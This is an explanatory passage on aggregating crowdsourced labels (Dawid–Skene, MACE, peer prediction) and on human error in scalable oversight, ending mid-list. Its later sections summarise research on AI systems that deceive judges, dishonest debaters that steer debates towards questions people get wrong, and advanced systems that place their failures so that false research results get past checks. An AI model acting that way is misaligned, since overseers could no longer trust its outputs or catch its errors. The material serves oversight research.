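The client could fill in the matrices by counting each rater's errors if they knew the true answers, and could work out the true answers with Bayes' rule if they knew the matrices, but they start with neither. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm therefore estimates each in turn from the other. In the implementation documented in Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the E-step uses the current matrices to estimate the probability of each possible answer to each item, and the M-step uses those probabilities to re-estimate the matrices.

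Here is one E-step. Suppose the current estimates are that two raters are right 85% of the time and three are coin-flippers, and that A and B are equally common. The first two raters answer A and the coin-flippers all answer B, so majority vote gives B. The model compares these two numbers:

- A: 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0452
- B: 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0014

The probability of A is 0.0452 / (0.0452 + 0.0014), or about 97%. The coin-flippers contribute the same factor to both lines, so their votes cancel out.

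In the M-step, the algorithm uses the item's probabilities of A and B as fractional counts. If a rater answered A, it adds 0.97 to their tally for "truth A, answered A" and 0.03 to their tally for "truth B, answered A". After tallying all the items, it divides each row of a rater's tallies by the row's total to get their new confusion matrix. The average probability of A over all items becomes the new estimate of how common A is. The algorithm repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

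When A and B are equally common and each rater is equally accurate on both, the E-step amounts to a weighted vote. A rater with accuracy p has a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.73 for a careful rater who is right 85% of the time, 1.10 for one who is right 75% of the time and 0 for a coin-flipper. A saboteur who is right only 15% of the time gets −1.73, so each of their votes counts as evidence for the other option. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) proves that no other way of combining the votes is more accurate if the client knows everyone's accuracy, even when some raters skip items.

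Full confusion matrices matter when raters lean towards one answer. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two raters choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. But only 20% of items belong to category 1, and the first two raters wrongly choose it for 40% and 30% of category 2 items. The third rater mislabels only 10% of category 1 items. The model therefore gives category 1 a probability of 11%, even though two of the three raters chose it.

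The raters' accuracy is unknown at first, so the algorithm usually begins with the majority vote. Suppose three careful raters and four coin-flippers answer a very large number of items. Their majority vote is right on 82% of them. Compared with this majority, the careful raters appear to be 79% accurate and the coin-flippers 61%. Both estimates are wrong, and the coin-flippers' is too high because their own votes count towards the majority. But the estimates rank the two groups correctly, and a vote weighted by them is right on 92% of the items. Further rounds bring this close to 94%, which is what the three careful raters would achieve on their own.

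EM can settle on estimates that no small change would improve but that are not the best overall, as Joglekar and colleagues note, although Dawid and Skene called it a "slow but sure" way to find the best-fitting estimates. Better starting values help. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) computes them from correlations among the raters' answers and proves how accurate the result will be. Its guarantee requires about twice as many raters and items to cut the share of wrong labels from 10% to 1%, while the guarantees for some earlier algorithms required about 100 times as many. The paper also proves that many labels will be wrong under any method if there are too few raters, given how informative they are on average.

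Another remedy is to start the model with an assumption about how accurate raters are. The documentation for Stan, a language for statistical modelling, suggests a mild one that, with two options, amounts to expecting 83% accuracy from each rater before seeing any data. Without this kind of assumption, fitting the model in Stan gives the same answer as the 1979 algorithm.

### Why three raters are enough

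Researchers can calculate raters' accuracy from their answers alone. The algebra is short when there are two options, the answers are balanced and each rater is equally accurate on both options.

Define a rater's edge as e = 2p − 1. It is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for a coin-flipper and −1 for someone who is always wrong. If q₁₂ is the share of items on which raters 1 and 2 agree, independence implies that

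2q₁₂ − 1 = e₁ × e₂

Three raters form three pairs, so there are three such equations for three unknown edges. Solving them for the first rater gives

e₁² = (2q₁₂ − 1)(2q₁₃ − 1) / (2q₂₃ − 1)

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 67.5% of the items, raters 1 and 3 on 60.5%, and raters 2 and 3 on 57.5%. Then e₁² = 0.35 × 0.21 / 0.15 = 0.49, so rater 1's edge is 0.7 and their accuracy is 85%. The same calculation gives 75% for rater 2 and 65% for rater 3.

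Agreement between two raters isn't enough to work out how accurate each one is. An agreement rate of 67.5% means only that their edges multiply to 0.35, which fits accuracies of 85% and 75% but also 100% and 67.5%. Adding a third rater who guesses at random doesn't help, because two of the three agreement rates are then 50% and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Bonald and Combes show that at least three raters have to be informative, however many others there are.

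The square root can be positive or negative, so agreement alone can't distinguish the three raters above from raters who are right 15%, 25% and 35% of the time. Swapping A and B in every rater's answers doesn't change who agrees with whom. Bonald and Combes rule out the second possibility by assuming that the raters are better than chance on average, and Joglekar and colleagues by assuming that every rater is. These assumptions are usually reasonable for paid raters who understood the instructions. Passonneau and Carpenter saw no sign of raters deliberately answering wrongly in any of their datasets, though they warn that the model can't separate true answers from lies if too many raters lie.

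Three raters are also enough in principle when A and B are not equally common and each rater has a different error rate for each. The seven unknowns are then two error rates per rater and the share of A. Three raters can produce eight patterns of answers, and because the frequencies of these patterns must add up to 100%, only seven of the frequencies are independent. Those seven are enough to determine the unknowns, except that swapping the true answers A and B throughout would fit equally well, but they leave no extra data for testing whether the model fits.

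This argument assumes that the client knows the agreement rates exactly. In practice the client has to estimate them from a limited number of items, and Joglekar and colleagues work out the margin of error. By their formulas, if three careful raters answer the same 100 items, the client can estimate each rater's accuracy to within about nine percentage points at 95% confidence. With 100 gold questions, the margin would be about seven points. Around 180 ordinary items therefore give the same precision as 100 gold questions, which makes them a good option for a client who needs answers to those items anyway.

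Agreement is much less informative when raters are weak, which is when checking them matters most. If all three raters are right only 65% of the time, the same formulas show that it takes about 860 ordinary items to match 100 gold questions. Bonald and Combes prove that every method faces this limit. The number of items needed grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/e, where e is the raters' edge over guessing, so halving everyone's edge means about 16 times as many items. Their algorithm comes close to the limit without repeated fitting. It applies the three-rater formula directly, picking for each rater the two others whose answers are most strongly correlated.

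### Relatives of the model

Dawid–Skene assumes that all items with the same true answer are equally hard, and it estimates each rater's confusion matrix separately. Most later models relax one of these assumptions or simplify the matrix.

GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, adds the difficulty of items. The chance that a rater answers correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ad))

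where a is the rater's ability and d is how easy the item is. A rater with an ability of 1.73 is right 85% of the time when d is 1, but only 61% of the time when d is 0.25. As d approaches zero, everyone's chance approaches 50%. A rater who disagrees with others mainly on items that divide everybody therefore loses less credit than one who slips on easy ones.

MACE (Hovy et al., 2013) is designed to detect spammers. It assumes that on each item a rater either gives the true answer or ignores the item and picks from a personal mix of answers, such as "always A" or an even split. The model estimates how often each rater ignores the item, and their mix. A coin-flipper ignores every item and is right only by luck. MACE models a careful rater who is right 85% of the time on two-answer items as someone who gives the true answer 70% of the time and flips a coin on the other 30%, since 0.7 + 0.15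 = 0.85. It therefore can't distinguish an honest mistake from a lapse in effort. However, it has far fewer parameters to estimate than a confusion matrix. With 15 possible answers, MACE needs 15 per rater, while a confusion matrix needs 210.

Partially pooled models help with raters who have answered only a few items. Someone who has been right on three items out of three probably isn't perfect. A partially pooled model also estimates how raters perform in general and pulls each individual's estimate towards the average, more strongly for raters with less data. If the average is 80% and the model gives it the weight of ten items, the estimate for this rater is (8 + 3) / 13, or 85%. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) studied labels from an online game in which half of the 294 players had labelled 13 items or fewer, while one had labelled 3,395.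 Estimating a separate matrix for every player would have produced a lot of noise.

The most recent of these related methods is from *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026), which fits the Rasch model from educational testing without the answer key it normally requires. The method starts from the majority vote, then alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating raters' abilities and items' difficulties. Extended versions also estimate how sharply each item separates strong raters from weak ones and how easy it is to guess. Another version adds an error matrix for each rater, which can show, for example, that someone often confuses two similar animals. The models have the same mirror-image problem as Dawid–Skene, but Wullschleger and colleagues argue that starting from the majority vote nearly always avoids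 it, because a flip is likely only if more than half the labels are wrong.

### How well the models do

Simulations are the most favourable test because the errors are independent by design. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, Beskorovainyi (2026) simulated 12 annotators labelling 1,500 yes-or-no items. Five were experts with 85–97% accuracy, five were mediocre at 58–72%, and two were at 35–50%. With three, five or seven votes per item, Dawid–Skene labelled six to seven percentage points more items correctly than majority vote. Its advantage shrank to 3.0–3.5 points without the two worst annotators. It grew to 8.7–10.8 points when annotators were more likely to miss a "yes" than a "no", an imbalance that confusion matrices can capture.

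Beskorovainyi also tested a simpler rule that a real labelling system had used. Each annotator starts with a weight of 1, gains 0.1 for agreeing with the weighted vote and loses 0.1 for disagreeing, up to a maximum of 2. This rule barely beat majority vote. Anyone who agrees more often than not eventually reaches the maximum, so experts and mediocre annotators typically ended with the same weight. With three votes per item, even the two worst annotators ended close to the maximum. The rule discarded the information in the agreement data that was needed to tell these annotators apart.

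Better labels matter only if they improve the client's results. When Beskorovainyi trained text classifiers on the simulated labels, the most accurate type of classifier scored 1.2 to 1.8 points higher with Dawid–Skene labels than with majority-vote labels. For a simpler type, the gain was less than one point.

Results with real people are more modest. Paun and colleagues compared six models on four language datasets and found that those with separate parameters for each rater generally did best. But they also found that models without any pooling, such as the original Dawid–Skene, could overfit, treating noise in a rater's few answers as a pattern.

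Wullschleger and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on six datasets for which experts had confirmed the true labels. The scores below are F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false labels and are close to plain accuracy here. The last column shows the scores for their simplest model with error matrices.

| Dataset | Answers per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | GLAD | MACE | Item response |
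|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-looking animals | 5 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 84.6 |
| Music genres | 4 | 69.4 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 79.8 | 78.6 |
| Film reviews | 6 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 10 | 91.7 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 92.2 | 93.1 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10H) | 51 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10N) | 3 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 91.5 |

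Modelling the raters helps most when they differ a lot. The music annotators' accuracy had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, and every model beat majority vote by at least seven points. With 51 answers per photograph, majority vote left no room for improvement. On the animal task, Dawid–Skene and the item response model did better than GLAD and MACE, presumably because people confuse particular pairs of species and only the first two models can learn which pairs.

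In the last row, Dawid–Skene does slightly but significantly worse than counting votes. The annotators there had similar accuracy, so there was little to gain from weighting them. Each image had only three labels, and the average annotator labelled about 20 images of each of the ten kinds, which isn't much for estimating a matrix with 90 free numbers. The most likely explanation is overfitting of the kind Paun and colleagues describe.

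The differences between the models are mostly small, and no model is best in every case. For a client with four or five answers per item and raters of mixed quality, replacing majority vote with almost any of these models helps a good deal, and choosing the best one adds much less.

These scores are about labels, but finding unreliable raters depends most on estimates of the raters' abilities. Wullschleger and colleagues also tested those estimates, fitting each item response model once with the true labels and once without. The two sets of estimates correlated strongly on every dataset except CIFAR10N, which had very few labels per image. So on five of the six datasets, a client without an answer key would have ranked the raters almost as well as one with a complete key. Estimates of item difficulty were less dependable.

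### Anchoring the model with gold questions

A client who has some gold questions can combine the two approaches. In the E-step, the algorithm fixes the probability of the known answer at 100% for each gold item, and everything else works as before. The gold items then provide direct evidence about the raters who answered them, and the model uses those raters' answers to estimate how reliable the others are.

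Even a few gold questions settle which of the two mirror-image solutions is right. For example, three raters are about 180 times as likely to all answer a gold question correctly if each is right 85% of the time as they are if each is right 15% of the time. Gold questions can also reveal an error that everyone shares, such as the students' low price guesses in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but only on the kinds of item they cover.

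Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used this approach to build VGGSounder, a test set of 15,446 short video clips for AI systems that process sound and pictures. For each clip, people decided which of a list of likely sounds and events they could hear or see, and the team treated each decision as a yes-or-no item. Four computer vision experts labelled 417 clips as a gold standard. Crowdworkers labelled clips in batches of 20 that each included two gold clips, and the team rejected batches with very poor results on the gold clips. For each clip, the team kept the three annotators with the best record on gold clips and combined their votes with Dawid–Skene.

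The algorithm held the answers to the gold items fixed and started each crowdworker's confusion matrix from their errors on those items instead of from the majority vote. The team's own experts had no record on gold items, so the model treated each expert as if they had already given 50 correct answers. An expert who then disagreed with the model's answer on five items out of 20 would have an estimated accuracy of 65 out of 70, or 93%, instead of 75%. This protects experts who are right when the crowd is wrong, but it also means the team assumed its experts were reliable instead of inferring it from agreement.

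The team found that, even with anchoring, Dawid–Skene deleted too many correct labels for common sounds such as wind and speech. They had a Gemini model review the labels on which Dawid–Skene and majority vote differed, and accepted its suggestions after checking them. The team doesn't explain the deletions. Many annotators may have ignored the same background sounds on the same clips, in which case Dawid–Skene would have counted their agreement as evidence that the sounds weren't there.

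## The case for paying raters by comparison with other raters

Gold questions and agreement statistics identify careless raters only after they have done some of the work badly. Others argue that clients should prevent carelessness by changing how they pay, because a rater on a flat fee per item earns the same whether or not they read the item. In one such scheme, called peer prediction, the client pays raters by comparing their answers with other raters' answers instead of with the truth. Its supporters try to design the comparison so that raters earn the most by making an effort and answering honestly, even when nobody can check their answers.

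In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) treat accuracy as something a rater chooses. For example, a student might pass a screening test and then grade classmates' work carelessly. The Dawid–Skene model would estimate the student's error rates, but it gives the student no reason to grade more carefully.

### Why paying for matches fails

The obvious scheme pays a rater one point whenever their answer matches another rater's. Two careful raters from the worked example would average 0.745 points per item, but if everyone answered A without reading anything, each rater would earn 1 point per item.

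Paying for matches can even make diligent raters lie. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example in which a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. After a bad experience, a buyer should still think there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one. If the buyer's pay depends on matching the next buyer's report, the best report is "good".

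### Scoring a forecast instead of a match

Miller and colleagues' solution, which gave peer prediction its name, is to turn each report into a forecast of another rater's report and pay for the quality of the forecast. The client forecasts a 54% chance that the next buyer will report "good" if the first buyer reports "bad", and a 71% chance if the first buyer reports "good". The client pays the first buyer the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the next buyer's report. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that people expect the highest score when the forecast matches their beliefs.

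A buyer who had a bad experience can expect these scores:

- Reporting "bad": 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69
- Reporting "good": 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

Raters earn more by answering honestly, and the client can add a constant to the payments so that none are negative. The buyer doesn't have to do this arithmetic but must trust the client to do it properly.

To reward effort as well, the client multiplies the scores by a large enough number. In this example, a buyer who tries the product and reports honestly expects −0.632, and one who reports "good" without trying it expects −0.656, a difference of only 0.024 points. If trying the product takes ten cents' worth of effort, each point has to be worth more than $4, and the pay for a single report then varies by more than $3.50, largely through luck. Miller and colleagues suggest averaging the scores against several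 other raters to reduce this variation.

The scheme has two larger problems. The client has to know how common good products are and how often buyers misjudge them, although past ratings may provide estimates. Honesty is also only one of several equilibria, situations where nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. If everyone always reports "good", each buyer scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, much better than honest buyers do. Miller and colleagues can make the payments sum to zero, so that raters can't all gain points by colluding, but colluding raters would still save themselves the effort of rating honestly.

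### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't require the client to know any probabilities in advance. Raters give their own answer and also predict what share of the other raters will give each answer. Someone who answers k scores

ln(xₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ xⱼ ln(yⱼ / xⱼ)

where xₖ is the share of raters who actually answered k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and yⱼ is this rater's own prediction for answer j. The first term rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The second rewards accurate predictions, with a weight of α.

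Suppose many careful raters judge an item whose true answer is A. Of these raters, 85% answer A and predict that 74.5% of the others will too. The 15% who answer B predict that only 25.5% will answer A. The geometric mean of the predictions for A is 63.4%, so A is surprisingly common, and the first term of the score for answering A is ln(0.85 / 0.634), or about 0.29. The first term for B is −0.69. If everyone blindly answers A and predicts that everyone else will, the actual share equals the predicted share and they all score zero.

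*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) points out that the scores sum to zero when α is 1, so honest raters also average zero even though they have done the work. With α at 0.5, the honest raters in this example would average about 0.07.

The method suits questions of taste, since it doesn't assume that a true answer exists. Prelec's group has applied it to artistic judgments, chess and medical diagnoses, according to MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum*. The method's main drawback is that the original proof requires an unlimited number of respondents per question, while most clients buy only a handful of answers. Later versions work for small groups, but Dasgupta and Ghosh note that in one of them blind agreement earns the highest possible reward. Getting enough respondents is less of a problem when they are machines. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* uses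 the score to train a language model not to tell users what they want to hear, and compares 64 responses at a time.

### Subtracting the agreement expected across different items

In Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, raters give only their answers, and two raters per item are enough as long as each rater judges several items. In the simplest version, the client picks one item that both raters judged, a second that only the first rater judged, and a third that only the other judged. The first rater gains a point if the two answers to the shared item match, and loses a point if their answer to the second item matches the other rater's answer to the third. Because the second and third items are different, a match between those answers comes only from the raters' habits.

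| Pair of raters | Match on the same item | Match across different items | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always answer A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two coin-flippers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Careful and coin-flipper | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two careful raters | 0.745 | 0.5 | 0.245 |
| Two deferring raters | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The monetary reward is the numerator in the formula for Cohen's kappa. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that it is an equilibrium for all raters to make an effort and answer honestly, and that no other equilibrium pays any rater more. They assume that each question has two possible answers and that a rater who makes no effort can only guess.

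Like kappa, the reward shrinks when one answer dominates. If 95% of an AI system's replies are harmless, two careful raters earn only 0.047 points per item, so each point must be worth about five times as much to reward the same effort.

### Coordinating on a cheap signal

The last row of the table shows a serious problem. Two deferring raters, who only copy, earn twice as much as two careful ones. The proof doesn't rule this out because it assumes that raters who do no work guess independently, and deferring raters don't.

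Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that raters nearly always have some signal like this that takes little effort to observe. A student grading an essay can see its length, formatting and grammar at a glance. The signal doesn't have to be related to quality, as long as everyone sees the same thing. For example, people comparing two AI answers could all pick the longer one.

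Their proof applies to any payment rule that uses only raters' reports and that the client can run without knowing how those reports should be distributed. Suppose raters can report a signal that takes no effort to observe and follows the same statistical pattern across raters as their careful judgements do. The rule must pay the same for either, because the client sees only the reports. Every rater is therefore better off if they all report the effortless signal. This shows that, under any such rule, honesty leaves everyone worse off in some situations, but not that it does so in all of them.

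In the worked example, a rater's average reward under the multi-task scheme depends on what the other raters do:

| | Other raters are careful | Other raters defer |
|---|---|---|
| This rater is careful | 0.245 | 0.175 |
| This rater defers | 0.175 | 0.5 |

If all the other raters are careful, a rater earns 0.07 more points by being careful than by deferring, which makes the effort worthwhile if the points are worth enough money. But a careful rater loses 0.325 points by disagreeing with the others if they all defer. Once only about 18% of the other raters defer, deferring pays more than being careful, even for someone who doesn't mind the work.

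### Paying for occasional checks against the truth

Gao and colleagues instead propose checking a random sample of answers against those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, and paying raters for agreement. Raters get a fixed amount for unchecked items. These spot checks work like gold questions, except that the client uses them to set pay rather than to remove raters.

Suppose judging an item carefully takes five cents' worth of effort and a point is worth $5. On a checked item, the client pays for matching the truth, minus the match rate expected when the answer and the truth come from different items. The careful rater earns 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35 points and the deferring rater earns 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. Judging carefully therefore earns an extra 0.10 points, or 50 cents, on each checked item. That covers the effort if the client checks at least 10% of items, whatever the other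 raters do.

Gao and colleagues prove that adding peer prediction on the unchecked items increases the number of checks the client needs, for every scheme they examined that doesn't need advance knowledge of how answers are distributed, including Dasgupta and Ghosh's. The peer payments give raters a reason to coordinate, which the checks then have to overcome. In this example, two deferring raters earn 0.255 points more than two careful ones on unchecked items, or about $1.28. With the same stakes on checked and unchecked items, the client has to check about 75% of items before raters are better off all being careful than all deferring.

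Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as very wasteful at the scale required. A client who can check only one item in a thousand would have to make a point worth $500 to keep the careful rater working. Gao and colleagues disagree partly because they ignore this expense, assuming that rewards cost the client nothing, as with grades or website badges. They also report that spot checks worked well over three years in a large class. Their result is less helpful to a client who pays in cash and has very few trusted answers, and it is no help to one who has none.

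### Stronger schemes and what they assume

If the client knows the AI system's answer to each item, they can remove the reward for copying it by calculating expected agreement separately for the items it answered A and the items it answered B. Within each group, deferring raters always give the same answer, so their expected agreement is 1 and their reward falls from 0.5 to 0. Two careful raters still earn 0.18. This is probably the best reply to the objection where it applies, but the client has to know what the raters are copying, so it wouldn't work against raters who all consult another chatbot or pick the longer answer.

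Gao and colleagues describe another approach, by de Alfaro and others, that gets more use from a few trusted answers. It arranges students in layers. The teacher checks the top layer, and students in each lower layer earn rewards by agreeing with the layer above. Honesty is the only equilibrium if students know which layer they are in and the top layer has enough reason to be honest.

Other researchers have looked for schemes that need weaker assumptions about raters' information. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) compares several schemes. Paying for matches is safe only if a rater who sees an answer thinks another rater is most likely to see the same one. The buyer with the bad experience breaks this condition. The "peer truth serum", which pays more for matching on rare answers, needs only that seeing an answer makes a rater think it more likely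 that others saw it too. The buyer meets this weaker condition, because a bad experience raises the chance that another buyer had one from 29% to 46%. "Correlated agreement", which extends Dasgupta and Ghosh's idea to more than two answers, works however raters' answers are related, but the client has to know or accurately estimate that relationship.

Even then, the guarantees apply to average scores, and they hold only if pay rises in proportion to the score. In the example where 95% of replies are harmless, careful raters answer "harmful" 18.5% of the time, and a match on that answer earns the top score of 5.4 points under the peer truth serum. A rater who always answers "harmful" averages 1.00 points per item, less than the careful rater's 1.15, but gets the top score three times as often. A bonus for reaching the top score would therefore favor a rater who answers "harmful" every time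 without reading the replies.

Clients like bonuses for top scorers because they are easier to budget for. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), for example, used the Bayesian truth serum with people recruited on Prolific and paid them a $5 "honesty bonus" if they scored in the top 10%. The usual proofs don't cover this payment rule.

Zhang and colleagues show that the client can restore the guarantee by using the score as the probability of winning a fixed prize, but the lottery adds noise, so pay tracks effort less closely. For questions with two answers, they propose "enforced agreement", in which the client sets how often each answer should appear, randomly flips enough of each rater's answers to meet that target, and then pays for matches. If everyone answers A and the target is an even split, the flips cut their agreement to 50%. Raters who defer would still agree every time if their answers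 were already evenly split.

### Tests with people and with AI systems

Experiments with people have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which participants answered truthfully and one, from 2014, in which they colluded on uninformative answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes the 2014 experiment, in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk played a very simple peer prediction game that showed them their potential earnings. They were less truthful than people who had no incentive to tell the truth. Many people are honest by default, and the payments gave them a reason to coordinate instead. But telling the truth in this game took no effort, so the experiment didn't test whether peer prediction gets lazy raters to work, which is the main reason to use it.

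Comparisons between schemes also depend on how researchers measure success. In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that existing measures gave different and sometimes contradictory results. They proposed a common scale for peer prediction schemes, based on spot-checking, and tested it in simulations.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scores AI systems by comparison with one another. A small language model predicts one system's answer, first on its own and then after seeing a second system's answer. The second system's score is the increase in the log probability that the small model assigns to the first system's answer. Nobody needs to know the correct answer, and the small model doesn't need to be able to work it out.

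They tested this on 37,079 questions from 85 fields. They first trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over answers with low scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the model doing the predicting had only 0.135 billion parameters. Training on the direct verdicts of a seven-billion-parameter model worked less well. In separate tests of detecting deception, direct judging did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5–20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

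However, the answers in the training experiment came from four copies of the same model, and the team had told only one of them to deceive, so honest answers were mostly used to predict other honest answers. Qiu and colleagues' proofs likewise cover a participant who deceives alone. They leave collusion, the problem Gao and colleagues raised, to further research.

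## The case for oversight methods that tolerate wrong human answers

Gold questions, agreement models and payment schemes all aim to get better answers from raters. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), among others, think this isn't enough, because the most serious errors come from people who are paying attention and doing their best. Screening can't remove an error that nearly every good rater would make. On this view, oversight methods have to give safe results even when some human answers are wrong.

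Tolerating some wrong answers changes which raters are a concern. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* focuses only on systematic errors, because random ones are expected to average out over the course of training. A rater who answers at random wastes the developer's money but doesn't push the AI system in any particular direction. Careful raters who share a blind spot are a bigger problem because their errors all push the system the same way.

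### Tasks on which careful people go wrong

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* sorts tasks by how well people can check them. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, while fuzzy tasks don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they can't explain how. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely believed without good evidence that light waves travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, and attention checks would not have caught this error.

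Physics recovered because experiments eventually exposed the mistake. The paper is about AI systems that do alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. But if reviewers in this field wrongly conclude that a new system is safe, the company may release it before anyone finds the error. Deciding whether a system is safe involves many judgements that are hard to supervise, such as how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about a much more capable one.

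Training on human feedback also leaves behind the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose an AI system's work contains 100 errors, and reviewers catch 90 of them. If training removes nine-tenths of the errors that reviewers catch and none of the others, 19 errors remain, and reviewers catch only nine. Their detection rate has fallen from 90% to 47%, although they are as careful as before. Something similar can happen with AI judges. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a model trained against one can learn to make wrong answers more convincing without getting more answers right. These errors can also fool judges from other model families, so switching judges may not help.

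AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of an AI that builds a test for hidden goals and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake.

The paper considers improving human judges by selecting and training them more carefully, giving them better software and having them review work in structured groups, but predicts that all this will fall short because human judgement is "fundamentally limited". It largely asserts this rather than demonstrating it, and UK AISI itself is still interested in improving judges. Its list of open research problems, *Cognitive Science*, includes the questions of whether it would help to give confident raters more weight, pool several people's answers or let raters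 discuss an item first. These methods should work well when the people who are wrong are unsure of themselves or outnumbered, but they are less promising for errors that most people make confidently.

Another response is to break the task into smaller questions, as debate and other scalable oversight methods do. Some of those questions will still be difficult to judge. The approach helps if each question is easier to judge than the whole, and the paper leaves open how often that is true of alignment research. The answers must also be combined. If ten papers all suggest that a system is safe but share one false assumption, they provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would.

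### Human error in the safety case for debate

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system in a given setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. After a fixed period, such as 12 hours, it returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The argument makes four main claims:

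1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of mistakes.
3. This share stays small while the agent is in use, because the developers keep training it.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few mistakes.

Human error threatens the second claim. In principle, developers could settle a question by laying out every possible argument and counterargument and having people judge every line of debate. This would take far too long, so two AI debaters follow a single line instead. If both play well, the result should match the conclusion human judges would have reached in the full version, so if the judges are systematically wrong, even a perfect debate reproduces their mistake.

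The safety case has to assume that people are not wrong too often about the world. Because the developers would train an AI model to stand in for the human judges, it also has to assume that the model is not wrong too often about what people would say. The first assumption is easier to test in mathematics, where people's answers can be compared with known ones, than in the areas where developers most need it. According to the paper, good human input will probably be one of the hardest parts of the case.

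For the fourth claim, the paper assumes the worst about any remaining mistakes. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions before the next reset, and 1% of them are bad in ways the judges miss. UK AISI's research agenda warns that a sufficiently advanced AI system might control where its failures fall, whereas ordinary learning theory would treat these ten actions as scattered at random. The developers therefore have to show that even ten well-chosen bad actions couldn't, for example, get a false research result past the final checks. They can plausibly show this only in low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions can't do much damage. The safety case sketch accepts that the most dangerous systems probably won't be used in such settings.

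### A bound on how often people are wrong

Geoffrey Irving's May 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, states the assumption about people mathematically. H is again the human oracle, and M is a computation that consults it, such as the full tree of arguments. The developers want M(H), the result M reaches when people answer its questions, to be safe.

M can deal with noise by asking often enough. If people are systematically wrong about something, M has to get round the problem by asking different questions. Irving thinks this is a lot to expect of M. A more realistic starting point is a computation that would be safe if people made only random errors, but isn't safe given the errors they really make. He therefore adds an assumption and looks for a method that is safe whenever it holds:

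Pr(H is wrong about x) ≤ ε, where x is a question drawn from μ

Here μ is a probability distribution over questions, which specifies how likely each one is to come up. The error bound ε is the largest share of those questions on which people are wrong. If ε is 1%, people are right about at least 99% of questions drawn from μ. Nobody has to know where the errors are. (How anyone could measure ε without an answer key is a separate problem.)

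Suppose an argument needs 200 human answers, all of them correct. If people make random errors 1% of the time, the chance that all 200 are right is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

Majority voting easily fixes this. If three people answer each question and the majority decides, the error rate per question drops to about 0.03%, and the chance that all 200 answers are right rises to 94%. With five people per question, that chance is 99.8%.

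Now suppose the errors are systematic, so that nearly everyone gets the same fixed 1% of μ wrong. If the argument used ordinary questions, about two of the 200 answers would be wrong on average, and asking more people wouldn't help. But training rewards debaters for winning, and a dishonest debater wins more often by leading the debate towards questions that people get wrong. If 30% of the questions end up in the bad 1%, about 60 of the 200 answers are wrong, even though people are still wrong on only 1% of μ.

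### Letting the opponent overrule people

Irving's proposed rule applies to a debate in which one AI system, Alice, tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and another, Bob, tries to show that it is false. It works as follows:

1. Bob chooses a classifier R, which marks each possible question with a 1 (reject people's answer) or a 0 (accept it).
2. R may reject at most a share ε of questions drawn from μ.
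3. Whenever the debate consults a person on a question that R rejects, Bob can replace the answer with any other.

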